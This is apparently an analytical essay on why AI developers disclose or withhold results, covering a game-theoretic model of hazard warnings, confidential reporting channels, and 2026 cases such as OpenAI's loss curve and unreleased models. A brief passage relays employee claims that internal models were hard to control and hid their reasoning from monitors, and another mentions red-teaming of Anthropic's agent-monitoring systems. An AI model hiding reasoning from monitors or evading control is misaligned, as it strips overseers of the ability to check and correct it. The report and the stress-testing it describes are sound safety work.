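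The developer gains b from warning, which Ding calls the return to reporting. This includes the value to the developer of a safer world and any outside reward. It also pays a cost for checking the evidence and removing dangerous details. The cost varies evenly between 0 and 12, and only the developer knows it. If the rival speeds up, an advanced developer loses 3, because it has a lead to protect, and any other developer loses 1. Write K for this loss and x for the chance that a warning makes the rival speed up. The share of developers with hazard evidence that warn is then:

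(b − Kx)/12

K is larger for advanced developers, so they warn less often whenever there is any chance of pursuit. If the return is 4 and a warning would cost 3, a developer that is not advanced publishes the warning, while an advanced developer with the same evidence stays silent.

### Why the rival responds only some of the time

Suppose the return to reporting is 4 and the rival always speeds up after a warning. Only 8% of advanced developers with hazard evidence would then warn, compared with 25% of the others. The chance that a warning came from an advanced developer would be 44%, below the 60% needed to make speeding up worthwhile, so the rival would do better to ignore warnings.

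If the rival never sped up, a third of each group would warn. Advanced developers would issue 70% of those warnings, so the rival would want to speed up after all.

The only stable outcome lies between these two. In it, 18% of advanced developers and 28% of the others warn, and the rival speeds up after 61% of warnings. The chance that a warning came from an advanced developer is exactly 60%, which leaves the rival indifferent between speeding up and not. The rival accepts the hazard as proven but discounts the warning as a sign of the developer's progress, because it knows that many advanced developers keep quiet.

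In this example, a rival learns little from a developer's silence. Only about 4% of projects produce a warning, so a rival that sees none lowers its estimate from 22% to 20%. In the original unraveling argument, by contrast, a rival can infer what a silent developer is hiding.

Real companies don't choose their responses at random, and the result doesn't require them to. Ding also considers rivals whose costs of speeding up differ, perhaps because some have spare computing power. A warning then triggers pursuit when it reaches a rival that can speed up at low cost. The developer can't see those costs, so the response looks random to it.

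### Rewards for warning

Rewarding warnings with money, legal protection or praise seems sensible if they protect the public. In Ding's example, a warning lowers the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points through defenders' work, while pursuit raises it by 4. Warnings therefore make an accident less likely only if fewer than 75% of them bring pursuit. The table shows the outcome at four levels of the return to reporting. The share that warns is the share of developers with hazard evidence who issue a warning.

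| Return to reporting | Advanced developers that warn | Others that warn | Warnings that bring pursuit | Change in accident risk (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 (no outside reward) | 3% | 5% | 11% | −0.020 |
| 2.475 | 11% | 18% | 38% | −0.039 |
| 4 | 18% | 28% | 61% | −0.024 |
| 7 | 33% | 50% | 100% | +0.077 |

A larger return leads to more warnings, but it also makes the rival more likely to speed up after each one. If the rival did not speed up more often, more advanced developers would be willing to warn, which would give it a clear reason to speed up. The safest return is 2.475. Above 4.95, warnings do more harm than good, and above 6.6 the rival speeds up after every warning.

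A regulator could easily miss the harm, because the chance that a warning came from an advanced developer stays at 60% for any return below 6.6. A regulator who checked that the published warnings were accurate and came from the same mix of developers as before would find nothing wrong while the race sped up.

Without an outside reward, warnings always lower the risk in this model. The reason is that the developer would suffer from an accident too. In the example an accident would cost it 25, and it gets nothing else from warning. It therefore warns only if:

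25(0.03 − 0.04x) ≥ reporting cost + market loss from pursuit

The left side is the developer's gain from a safer world, minus the danger that pursuit adds. The right side is positive, so the left side must be too, since no developer would accept a loss to make itself less safe. The same accident would harm everyone, so a warning that lowers the developer's risk also lowers everyone else's.

An outside reward, such as publicity, breaks this link. If Altman was right and Anthropic's warning was partly marketing, Anthropic may have had a reason to publish it even if the pursuit it caused did more harm than the patches did good. Anthropic's willingness to publish would then not prove that the warning was beneficial, but that would not show that it did harm. Project Glasswing could also bring in revenue, since participants pay for the model once their credits run out.

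When the return is very low (1 or less), there is a second equilibrium in which nobody warns, because the rival would take any warning as a sign that the developer is advanced and speed up. Ding considers this equilibrium fragile because the less advanced developers have the most to gain from warning, and a rival that realised this would not speed up in response.

### Adding a confidential channel

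A developer might instead report the hazard privately to defenders, so that the rival learns nothing. Ding supposes that a private report reaches fewer defenders and lowers accident risk by 2 points rather than 3. On that assumption, if the return to a public warning is 4, the return to a private report is 3.75.

An advanced developer gains an extra 0.25 by going public but loses 3 if the rival speeds up. It prefers a public warning only if the chance of the rival speeding up is below 0.25/3, or about 8%. If the chance were higher, every advanced developer would report privately, so public warnings would come only from the others and the rival would have no reason to speed up. If the chance were lower, every advanced developer would go public and the rival would speed up every time. The chance that the rival speeds up after a public warning therefore settles at about 8%, down from 61%.

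The other developers still report publicly because they have less to fear from pursuit. About 33% of those with hazard evidence now do so. The share of advanced developers that report rises from 18% to 31%, and about two-thirds of those that report do so publicly. The reduction in accident risk grows from 0.024 to 0.159 percentage points. A confidential channel alone, with the same reach and reward, would reduce the risk by 0.125 points, so most of the improvement comes from allowing secrecy.

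The second channel also makes rewards safer. If public and private reports earn the same reward, raising that reward leaves the difference between the two kinds of report at 0.25, so the chance of pursuit stays at 8%.

Anthropic disclosed information both privately and publicly. It reported unpatched flaws to maintainers in private, and some partners had been using the model for several weeks before the public announcement. A purely private approach would have been hard to sustain with more than 50 organisations involved, some of them competitors or close partners of competitors. Ding, by contrast, assumes that private reports never leak to the rival.

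### How well the assumptions fit

The safety result depends on accidents harming the developer as well as everyone else. A disaster that turns the public against the whole industry would meet that condition, but most cyberattacks hurt banks, hospitals and their customers. Anthropic benefits when maintainers repair the operating systems it uses, but it may lose very little if a rival's rushed model helps criminals rob somebody else.

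Suppose the developer ignores the accident risk that pursuit creates. Its loss from pursuit falls from 3 to 2 if it is advanced, and from 1 to 0 if it isn't. Without an outside reward, the chance of pursuit after a warning rises only from 11% to 13%, so warnings still make the world safer. That would change if the developer's stake in preventing accidents were about six times as large, because it would publish many more warnings and the rival would respond to most of them. The result is therefore fairly robust in this example, but no longer guaranteed.

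The assumption that a warning reveals nothing directly about progress clearly fails for Mythos, as Ding acknowledges, because Anthropic published benchmark scores alongside the warning. In the model, if a warning also revealed whether the developer was advanced, it would always lead to pursuit of advanced developers and never of the others. With a return of 4, the share of advanced developers that warn would fall from 18% to 8%, while the share of others would rise from 28% to 33%. Accident risk would fall by 0.048 points, twice as much as before. All of that reduction would come from the less advanced developers, and each warning from an advanced one would raise the risk by a point.

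The model suggests that a developer in Anthropic's position would usually keep quiet, yet Anthropic published both the hazard and the scores. Perhaps it had an unusually large amount to gain from publishing, commercially or otherwise, or expected to lose little from rivals' pursuit. It wrote that such capabilities would soon spread anyway, and rivals already working at full speed can't accelerate in response. The model also allows some advanced developers to warn simply because disclosure does them little harm, so a single case can't refute it.

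All the figures depend on parameters Ding chose for illustration, and some results are sensitive to them. If 80% of developers with hazard evidence were advanced instead of 70%, a return of 4 would lead to pursuit after 95% of warnings, and warnings would raise accident risk. If the share were 60% or less, there would be no pursuit. The effects are also small. The chance of an accident without any warnings is 3.6% in the example, so even the confidential channel removes less than a twentieth of that risk.

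Ding proves the main result, that higher rewards increase both warnings and pursuit, for a wide range of reporting costs and also when rivals differ. When rivals' costs differ, however, the 60% figure is no longer constant and rises slightly as rewards increase. If the developer's lead is too large for anyone to close, news of progress discourages the rival, and advanced developers become more willing to warn than less advanced ones.

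### Duties to publish and the incentive to test

The model assumes that the developer has tested for the hazard. A legal duty to publish can change whether it does. Friehe and Schulte (2026), whom Ding cites on this point, compare mandatory and voluntary disclosure of product risks when firms decide whether to test. They examine the roles of product liability, what others can observe, and the correlation between different products' risks. This correlation is probably high for AI developers, since a hazard in one model suggests that similar models have it too.

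*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2012) finds that firms test more for product risks when they can hide a bad result, as Matthews and Postlewaite found for quality. Voluntary disclosure may therefore be better for society overall, depending on liability. Firms still test more under voluntary disclosure if they pay for harm only when they were negligent. If they must pay for all the harm their products cause, they no longer care whether consumers know the risk, and mandatory and voluntary disclosure work equally well.

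We can use Ding's numbers to estimate how strong the effect might be for hazard warnings. Suppose a developer decides whether to test before it knows how advanced it is or what a report would cost, and the return to reporting is 4. If reporting is voluntary, the chance to warn makes a test worth about 0.06 on average. If the developer must publish any hazard it finds, testing instead lowers its payoff by about 0.88 on average, because the rival always speeds up and the developer has to report even when the cost is high. A duty to report confidentially reduces the loss to 0.45.

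If developers kept testing under either rule, requiring them to publish every hazard would raise accident risk by 0.2 percentage points, while requiring them to report every hazard confidentially would lower it by 0.4 points. Publication raises the risk because advanced developers can't stay silent. They then issue 70% of warnings, so the rival no longer doubts that a warning signals progress and always responds.

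The danger of discouraging tests is probably smaller for hacking than for biological weapons, because the tests a company needs to improve a coding model will often also show whether the model can break into software.

### A clearing house for hazard reports

Two years before Mythos, *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposed a confidential channel, run by the US government, for reporting dangerous AI capabilities. The authors consulted 66 experts and borrowed the idea from computer security, where people who find a flaw usually tell the maintainer before the public. Developers, outside testers and others would report to a central coordinator, who would pass serious reports to whoever could act on them, such as the national cybersecurity agency, CISA, for a cyber threat. The paper estimated that an office of 15 people could handle between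 100 and 1,000 reports a year for about $8 million.

One of their hypothetical cases resembles what happened in 2026. Partway through training, a company discovers that its model is much better than earlier ones at breaking into critical infrastructure. It tells the coordinator, and CISA confirms the result. Government agencies then use the model to find and fix flaws. When a hostile country builds a similar model a year later, its attacks have little effect. Anthropic also used its model to help defenders and was in discussions with US officials, but it chose the defenders itself and told the public before maintainers had fixed most of the flaws.

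Several of the paper's safeguards would lower the cost of reporting. Reports would leave out a model's architecture, training data and training techniques. Agencies could sign agreements not to pass information to a company's competitors, and trade secrets would be exempt from public-records requests. For companies that want to share safety information with each other, the paper suggests a limited exemption from antitrust law. It cites a 2014 statement by American antitrust authorities that sharing information about cyber threats would not usually cause firms legal trouble, but notes that information about AI capabilities is more commercially sensitive.

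Other parts of the proposal would weaken the secrecy that makes a confidential channel useful in Ding's model. O'Brien and colleagues count the leading AI companies among the defenders who might receive reports, partly so that these companies can check their own models for the same hazard. A rival that received even a bare warning would learn as much from it as from a public one. The reports would also include how much computing power and how many chips of each kind the developer used, so a leak would give rivals a fairly direct measure of its progress. The coordinator could send rivals a test for the hazard without naming the developer that found it, but there are so few companies at the frontier that rivals might well guess which one it was.

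The proposal was written around an executive order by President Biden that required some reporting of dangerous capabilities, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. A California regulator now receives regular, confidential summaries of the risks from internal models, but these don't automatically reach the people who could fix a flaw. In April 2026, Anthropic had to assemble its own group of defenders, and a smaller developer with the same discovery might not have been able to.

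## Checking the predictions against what developers have done

Ambition can explain almost any announcement and caution almost any silence, so it is easy to fit a model to an episode once the outcome is known. Asking the same six questions about every episode makes this harder:

1. What did the developer reveal: a release, a result, evidence or a method?
2. Could outsiders check it?
3. Who gained?
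4. What did it cost the developer?
5. What would each model have predicted beforehand?
6. What else would explain it?

A developer's action supports a model only if the action was more likely under that model than under the other explanations. Suppose a forecaster gives a model and a rival explanation a 50% chance each. If the action was 80% likely under the model and 60% likely under the rival, the forecaster should raise the model's probability only slightly, to 57%. If it was only 10% likely under the rival, the model's probability should rise to 89%.

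### OpenAI publishes its training record

Before an AI model learns to follow instructions, its developer trains it to predict the next piece of text in a large collection of documents. Developers measure the success of this stage, called pretraining, by the loss, or log-perplexity. As Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, the loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. A lower loss means better predictions. At a loss of 0.91, the model typically gives the correct next piece a probability of about 40%, and at 0.76, about 47%.

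On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's losses for models going back to GPT-3.5. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) admitted that the figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but thought the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed this. He wants developers to adopt common limits, with each promising not to pass a given limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

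The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The model that started producing groundbreaking mathematics had a loss of about 0.76, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the record. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old pace and less than five months at the new one.

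Outsiders can't check much of this, because the test text comes from OpenAI's own code and customers don't get the raw pretrained models. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) suggests that a change in how OpenAI's models split up text may have distorted the comparison with the oldest ones. It also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's suspicion that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. The blog's author doubts that, but notes that OpenAI admits the test set is small.

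The loss also measures only part of what a model can do. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later training stage in which a model learns by trial and error.

Pachocki's remark about competitors is a rare case of a developer publicly acknowledging a proprietary cost, though the cost was probably modest. OpenAI plotted its losses against dates. Raschka would have liked to see them plotted against the computing power used in training, but that would have shown rivals how efficiently OpenAI trains its models, which is much closer to revealing a method.

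Rivals may also have already known most of what the disclosure revealed. In *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a contributor to the forum LessWrong argues that the bend in the curve matches public information. On this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, solved the problem with a model code-named Spud in about March 2026, and then caught up quickly. The contributor says METR should have included this as the default explanation, but doesn't claim it is certainly right. If it is right, the faster pace may not last, and a well-informed rival learned little from the disclosure. In the earlier formula for the expected cost, (1 − r)L, the chance r that the rival already knew would then have been high.

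The timing is the most informative part of the episode. A record like this would have looked bad in 2024 or 2025, since GPT-5.2 was little better than GPT-4 on this measure almost three years later, according to Don't Worry About the Vase. OpenAI published about nine months after the results began to improve. Doubt about whether the company had the information can't explain the earlier silence, because everyone knew it measured its losses. The fixed-cost model can explain it, because disclosing a flat curve that would impress nobody isn't worth even a small cost. Disclosure becomes worthwhile when the curve is better than outsiders expect.

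The record therefore shows in hindsight what had gone undisclosed, which is unusual. The news was disappointing, as the original unraveling argument would suggest. Many outsiders seem to have guessed this, since people were already debating whether pretraining had reached a plateau.

OpenAI's stated reason, safety, would also explain the disclosure. The leading developers had agreed in September to work on common safety standards, and Sam Altman linked the post to that work. The proposal could be sincere even if its timing helped OpenAI. If the curve flattens again, whether OpenAI keeps publishing will distinguish the two explanations, because a company seeking shared limits would continue and one trying to impress investors would stop. OpenAI may also prefer a limit that suits it. Anthropic has warned that a limit on loss would give developers a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning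 instead, which has its own safety problems.

### Anthropic replies

Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December, 12 days after OpenAI. Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that laboratories rarely share such data and that he was "responding in kind". Between the two publications, Don't Worry About the Vase called on Anthropic and Google to publish their figures and quoted Ajeya Cotra of METR, who hoped other companies would follow.

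This resembles the way other banks followed Citibank, but Dye's model, the usual explanation, doesn't fit. In that model, a rival's announcement puts pressure on a silent company by making investors more confident that it has information to disclose, and nobody doubted that Anthropic had loss figures. OpenAI's post more likely raised the penalty for silence, because Anthropic publicly favours pacing the frontier and would have looked evasive if it had withheld a number its rival had just published. Kaplan's words suggest a simpler motive, reciprocity, which none of the models includes.

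The episode also counts against a prediction of the model by Kartik and colleagues, that when disclosure is costly, evidence from one developer makes another less willing to add its own. In this case, one developer's evidence apparently made another more willing. But the model assumes that the two developers have separate evidence about the same question, and Anthropic's figures were mostly evidence about Anthropic.

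Expert readers still disagree about what the figures mean. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports on a research note of 5 December in which METR tries to explain why OpenAI's loss broke its trend when two broader capability indices did not. METR hypothesizes that models differ in how well they use additional output, the text they write while working on a problem. It says the note was reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports. If specialists need weeks to interpret a disclosure, ordinary investors will probably respond more to the fact that it was published than to its content, as in Bertomeu and colleagues' model of noisy interpretation.

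### Proofs from models that nobody can use

On 5 October 2026, Alman and Vassilevska Williams refuted two standard assumptions in computer science with their paper *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...*. The 3SUM problem is to determine whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network. Researchers had long assumed that the running-time exponent could not fall below 2 for the first problem or 3 for the second. The paper reduced them to 1.9992 and 2.9995. In a note on the write-up, Vassilevska Williams wrote that an internal Anthropic model had produced the proof and that she and Alman had simplified and strengthened it.

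Mills (2026) reports in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that an unreleased research version of Claude was behind a proof of the Riemann hypothesis presented by an Anthropic mathematician. The hypothesis concerns prime numbers and had gone unproved since the nineteenth century. OpenAI also has an unreleased model that contributed to hundreds of other mathematical proofs.

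In each case the public got a result and strong evidence for it, but not the model or the method that produced it. Outsiders could check the theorem, as with any published proof, but not how much help the model had. Alman and Vassilevska Williams reworked the 3SUM proof themselves, so their account is more reliable than a press office's, but they could see only what the model had written.

Publishing a proof avoids most of the costs of disclosure. A proof takes little money to verify, a rival can't train a good copy of the model on it alone, and it doesn't help a thief. Releasing the model would bring all of those problems. The cost model therefore predicts what developers have done, which is to impress people with proofs and avoid releasing the model.

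The prediction that fear of pursuit by rivals keeps developers from disclosing surprising results fits this case less well. Anthropic's results were very surprising, and disclosing them showed every rival what an AI system could do. Perhaps Anthropic thought its rivals were already working as fast as they could. It also had an unusual amount to gain from investors' attention, since it was preparing to go public that autumn.

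Scientific custom is a strong rival explanation. Mathematicians publish theorems to get credit, and if they wait, someone else may publish first. Both custom and the cost model make publication likely, so these proofs do little to distinguish between them. A better test would be a result that is just as easy to check but helps competitors, such as a much faster way to train models. The cost model predicts that a developer would keep such a result private, whereas custom would still favour publishing it.

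### A race that began with a rumour

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million-dollar prize for settling whether their solutions can break down. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced on a call with reporters that its AI agents had found a solution in which the fluid's speed becomes infinite under a smooth outside force. According to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof*, nobody outside the company had seen the proof at that point. The mathematicians in dispute with OpenAI, however, had already published machine-checkable files of their own. OpenAI then published a computer-checked proof, which settled the mathematics.

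The announcement also revealed part of the gap between OpenAI's internal and public models. ClawBeat's *OpenAI's secret model settles a $1M math problem* (2026) reports that the company used an unreleased model, which it called "significantly more capable" than its newly launched GPT-6 Astra. About 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours, at a cost in the millions of dollars. The prize would not have covered the computing bill, so OpenAI must have expected to gain mainly in reputation. The announcement also gave rivals a rough idea of the budget. If the bill was between $2 million and $10 million, each agent-hour cost about $2 to $11.

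Ding reports that OpenAI says it started work within days of hearing rumours of an outside breakthrough. The outside work, then unpublished, was by Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up their method after hearing about the work. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Says 10,000 AI Agents Solved $1M Maths Problem* (2026) describes this as an allegation that OpenAI capitalised on leaked research details. Buckmaster had also been using Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and asked whether his drafts could have ended up in the training data for the model that found the proof.

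OpenAI denies having seen the pair's work. It says that Buckmaster's prompts to Codex in the two months before the result could not have influenced its model, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026). According to ClawBeat, OpenAI did not explicitly rule out that customers' data improves its models in general. Both could be true, because a model finished before those two months could not have learned from the prompts. Nobody has published evidence that would settle the disagreement.

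The dispute matters for disclosure theory as well as for credit. If OpenAI heard only that somebody had made a breakthrough, then learning that the problem was solvable was enough to prompt an expensive effort that succeeded in under four days, and hiding the method would have done little to protect the discoverers. If OpenAI also learned details of the method, the episode is closer to ordinary copying, and keeping the method secret might still have worked.

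Either way, a rumour of a rival's progress drew OpenAI into the race instead of keeping it out. One reason, from the earlier calculation, is that the more a success surprises a rival, the smaller the chance of winning the rival needs for pursuit to be worthwhile. Most people had thought the problem extremely hard, so a fairly small chance of finishing first would have been enough. OpenAI could also still win, because the discoverers had not published.

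OpenAI might have attempted Navier–Stokes even without the rumour, because it had a new model that was unusually good at mathematics and was trying it on many problems. The rumour would then have affected only when it did so. To check this, a forecaster would need OpenAI's list of planned projects from before the rumour.

OpenAI's decision to announce its own result is much easier to explain and so less useful to a forecaster. Its closest rivals already had most of the knowledge, so the announcement gave away little, and OpenAI risked losing the credit each day it waited. Nearly every model predicts disclosure in that situation.

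Buckmaster and Alpöge kept working after losing the first race. A harder version of the problem was still open, so they still had a reason to compete. On 20 November they released a proof of breakdown with no outside force, produced with heavy use of AI, as Terence Tao described in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (November 2026).

### Employees' accounts of unreleased models

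Some disclosures in 2026 were not the companies' choice. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills in November that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Many employees no longer believed such models could be released safely. The sources also said the models were hard or impossible to control in internal tests, and reported arguments over whether to keep future frontier models inside the companies or stop training new ones.

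Readers can check only part of this. The mathematical proofs confirm that strong unreleased models exist, but they don't confirm some sources' claim that the models hide their reasoning from the people monitoring them. The accounts also contain no scores. The 4.1-point lead that METR reported for Anthropic's best internal model in its October assessment is clear, but "far more powerful" suggests a larger one. Newer models may have widened the gap by late November, or people who work with a model every day may notice improvements that a combined index understates.

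The sources had reasons to talk, since employees who want their companies to slow down gain when the public hears that the models are frightening. The companies may also benefit, because a model too powerful to release sounds valuable to investors. Neither company disputed having such models in the replies that Mills quotes. An OpenAI spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company had delayed pretraining of a recent model to allow for more security.

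At least five motives would lead a developer to keep its strongest model for internal use: concern about danger to the public, fear of copying, fear of theft, a shortage of chips, and the advantage of being the only user. These motives would lead to different kinds of access. A developer worried about danger would still give access to carefully chosen outsiders, and one short of chips would sell access at a high price until more arrived. A developer that wanted the advantage for itself would refuse access to anyone who might pass it on. Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview, with Google among the partners, fits concern about danger much better than a wish to keep the model from rivals. However, a single case from April is weak evidence about models that exist in November.

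### What researchers expected

Field, Douglas and Krueger asked 25 researchers what developers would do with models that could meaningfully speed up AI research (*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, 2026). Of the 20 who clearly addressed the question, ten expected developers to keep such models internal, four expected public release, and six gave mixed answers, such as that it would depend on the company.

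| Reason | Interviews that mentioned it |
|---|---|
| **For keeping the model internal** | |
| Release would help competitors | 12 |
| Computing power is scarce | 10 |
| Security, or fear that the ability would spread | 6 |
| **For releasing it** | |
| Need for revenue and investment | 10 |
| Government intervention | 7 |

The disclosure models in earlier sections left out the scarcity of computing power. One participant suggested that $100,000 of computing might do research worth $1 million in salaries. If that were right, customers would have to pay ten times what the computing costs for selling it to be as good as using it for research. Releasing a model takes chips away from research, but announcing a result or publishing a proof does not, so scarcity also predicts the pattern of announced but unreleased models.

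The same need for chips is also the basis for the opposing argument, because somebody has to pay for computing power before a company can use it for research. A startup founder told Field and colleagues that people overestimate the chance of secrecy, because laboratories have to raise another $20 billion every year and need revenue growth to do it.

These numbers are only a rough guide. Even if the 20 people were a random sample, the true share expecting secrecy could be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. The researchers invited 182 people, and ten of the 25 who took part came through personal contacts or recommendations, so the sample was not random. An AI model, Claude, sorted the answers into categories. The interviews took place in August and September 2025, before most of the events in this section.

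So far the plurality forecast looks too simple. According to METR, AI roughly doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, yet the company's best public model in October was only a few points behind its best internal one. Developers have sold models that can help with AI research and kept slightly better ones for themselves. Field and colleagues report that one participant expected a similar arrangement, in which a company would train a very strong model, keep it, and use it to produce cheaper versions for customers. The accounts in Axios suggest that developers may be moving towards secrecy, but for safety reasons, which the interviewed researchers mentioned less often than competition.

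### Scores published, methods withheld

Developers generally publish how well a model performs and withhold how they built it. METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic is a detailed example because METR could describe the withheld part.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), a personal commentary by a METR researcher who did not work on the assessment, shows what was disclosed and what was not. Readers learned that the pace of progress had doubled and that the assessors believed AI automation was the main reason the faster pace was continuing, but not why the assessors believed this. An outsider can use the conclusion to judge Anthropic, while a competitor would want the reasons, which might show which parts of research to automate first.

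The assessment also bears on the prediction that developers become vague near a line that brings new duties. Anthropic's safety policy defines a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. The threshold is met when capability is improving, or is expected to improve, at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to research, and automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic wrote in its registration statement for investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. After reading METR's report, Cotra concluded that the company had probably already crossed it. The theory predicts Anthropic's vague wording, but an honest company would have used it too, because METR's estimates of the speed-up ranged from well below twofold to well above it.

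The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Stanford researchers and colleagues first published in 2023, scores companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. The average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to about 40 in the December 2025 edition. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their training computation, and the use and effects of their models after release. The first two concern method, which supports the pattern.

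The fall in scores is less reliable evidence of a trend. Part of it comes from changes in the 2025 edition, which added tougher questions and assessed Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. Many questions also concern facts that a company might not have collected, so a low score can mean either that a company is withholding answers or that it doesn't have them.

The ranking of companies fits the theory only loosely. IBM, which scored 95, sells mainly to businesses that want assurance and has no lead in frontier models to protect, so it gains more from disclosure and risks less. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI scored in the middle, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored lowest, with 14 each. If companies were secretive only because they had something worth copying, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI should have scored lowest. The index's makers suggest that the large developers avoid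 the embarrassment of a very low score but have little incentive to lead on transparency.

OpenAI's loss record shows that "scores but not methods" needs a small correction. The loss is a score, yet Kaplan describes sharing it as rare, and OpenAI kept it private for years. Developers freely publish scores for the finished product but are more careful with numbers that describe a stage of production, because a rival can use those to learn where an advance came from.

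### How well each model fits

| Model | Prediction | What happened | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free, checkable evidence | All but the weakest disclose | Developers publish scores for models they sell, but much less about internal ones | Good for public models, poor for internal ones |
| Cost of disclosure | Developers show good results in the cheapest convincing form | Proofs came without the models, and losses without the computing power used | Good, but custom and safety predict much the same |
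| Doubt about what a developer has | Silence reveals little when outsiders don't know a model exists | Outsiders learned of strong internal models from proofs and employees | The assumption holds, but the prediction is untested |
| Pursuit | Developers hide surprising results that rivals could repeat | OpenAI chased a rumour within days, yet developers still announced surprising results | Good for rivals' reactions, poor for disclosure |
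| Deterrence | News of a lead makes rivals give up | OpenAI joined the Navier–Stokes race after hearing of one | Poor |
| Pressure from a rival's disclosure | Disclosures come in groups | Anthropic published its losses 12 days after OpenAI | Good, in one case |
| Duties above a threshold | Developers near the line are vague | Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" its threshold | Good, in one case |
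| Hazard warnings that reveal progress | Advanced developers usually stay quiet | Anthropic published both the hazard and the scores for Mythos Preview | Poor, in one case |

The cost model fits developers' behavior best, partly because it is flexible. A forecaster who can choose the size of the cost after the event can explain nearly any decision. The model is more convincing when it predicts which form of disclosure a developer will choose, because outsiders can compare the costs of different forms beforehand. The record on pursuit suggests that developers either underestimate how quickly rivals react, as the students in Jansen and Pollak's experiment might have, or value the admiration of investors and recruits more than the time they lose.

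### What the record leaves out

Observers can't count results that developers successfully hide, so they overestimate how often developers disclose. Suppose developers have ten important results, announce four and hide six, and two of the hidden ones leak. An observer who counts only the six known results will conclude that developers disclose two-thirds of them, when the true share is 40%. The error is largest for the best-kept secrets, which are also the ones forecasters most want to know about.

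The known cases are unrepresentative in other ways too. Nearly all of them involve Anthropic or OpenAI, and several influenced one another within a few months. Anthropic's loss curve, for example, was a reply to OpenAI's, so the two are not independent evidence. Mathematical results probably appear so often because they are easy to publish, and a forecaster who relied on them would overestimate how open developers will be about commercially valuable work.

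An announcement may also be advertising. Sam Altman made that complaint about Mythos, and others could make it about a proof whose computing bill exceeded the prize. Advertising can be accurate, since a theorem is true whatever the company's reason for proving it. But a company that advertises its best result out of hundreds of attempts has shown only what its model can occasionally do, so a forecaster shouldn't infer that the model usually performs that well.

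Older industries have better records of what silent firms could have disclosed. Researchers can look up drug trials that a company registered but never reported, and patent applications that a company filed but never announced. AI has no public register of finished training runs or completed evaluations, so an outsider usually learns that a developer withheld something only when the developer, or somebody who works there, says so.

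## Rules and commitments that would change the choice

A developer that decides what to publish after seeing its results will tend to publish the ones that suit it. If it commits to a publication rule before it knows the results, it gives up that choice. It may gain from the commitment even if it would later want to break it.

### Why a developer would bind itself

Suppose customers and regulators would offer a developer advantages worth 10 if they could rely on it to report every serious safety problem. Its next model has a 20% chance of such a problem, and reporting one would cost 30. Before training starts, the promise to report is worth 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 4, so the developer wants to make it. But if the problem appears, breaking the promise saves 30. Customers and regulators can foresee this, so they will offer the advantages only if the expected penalty for a breach is more than 30. If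 outsiders would discover half of all breaches, the penalty for a discovered breach must be more than 60.

The developer also has to promise before it knows the chance, p, that its model has a problem. If it already knows p, the promise is worth 10 − 30p to it, so it will promise only if p is below one third. A refusal to promise then suggests bad news, much as silence does.

A promise to publish every capability score is harder to explain, because publishing costs something and doesn't raise a developer's average valuation. Outsiders' estimates are right on average under any policy. The promise must therefore bring some other benefit, such as a matching promise from a rival. In one of Darrough's cases, two firms would both earn more if they shared what they knew about demand, but neither would share on its own. A mutual commitment solves this if each firm can check that the other is keeping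 it.

### What makes the promise credible

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) calls for developers to slow the growth of AI capabilities so that work on preventing risks can keep up. The plan's first step is for companies to accept embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with roughly the access of an employee. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, highlights Amodei's reason, which is that although Anthropic's reports on its models run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

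Anthropic has committed to this step and has begun working with such evaluators. An evaluator who works inside a company is more likely to notice a breach and can find faults the company missed. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal AI agents and found several new weaknesses. But an evaluator makes a company's promise of full disclosure credible only if the evaluator can publish without the company's consent. Anthropic's redactions in METR's assessment show how much control the company still has over the evidence.

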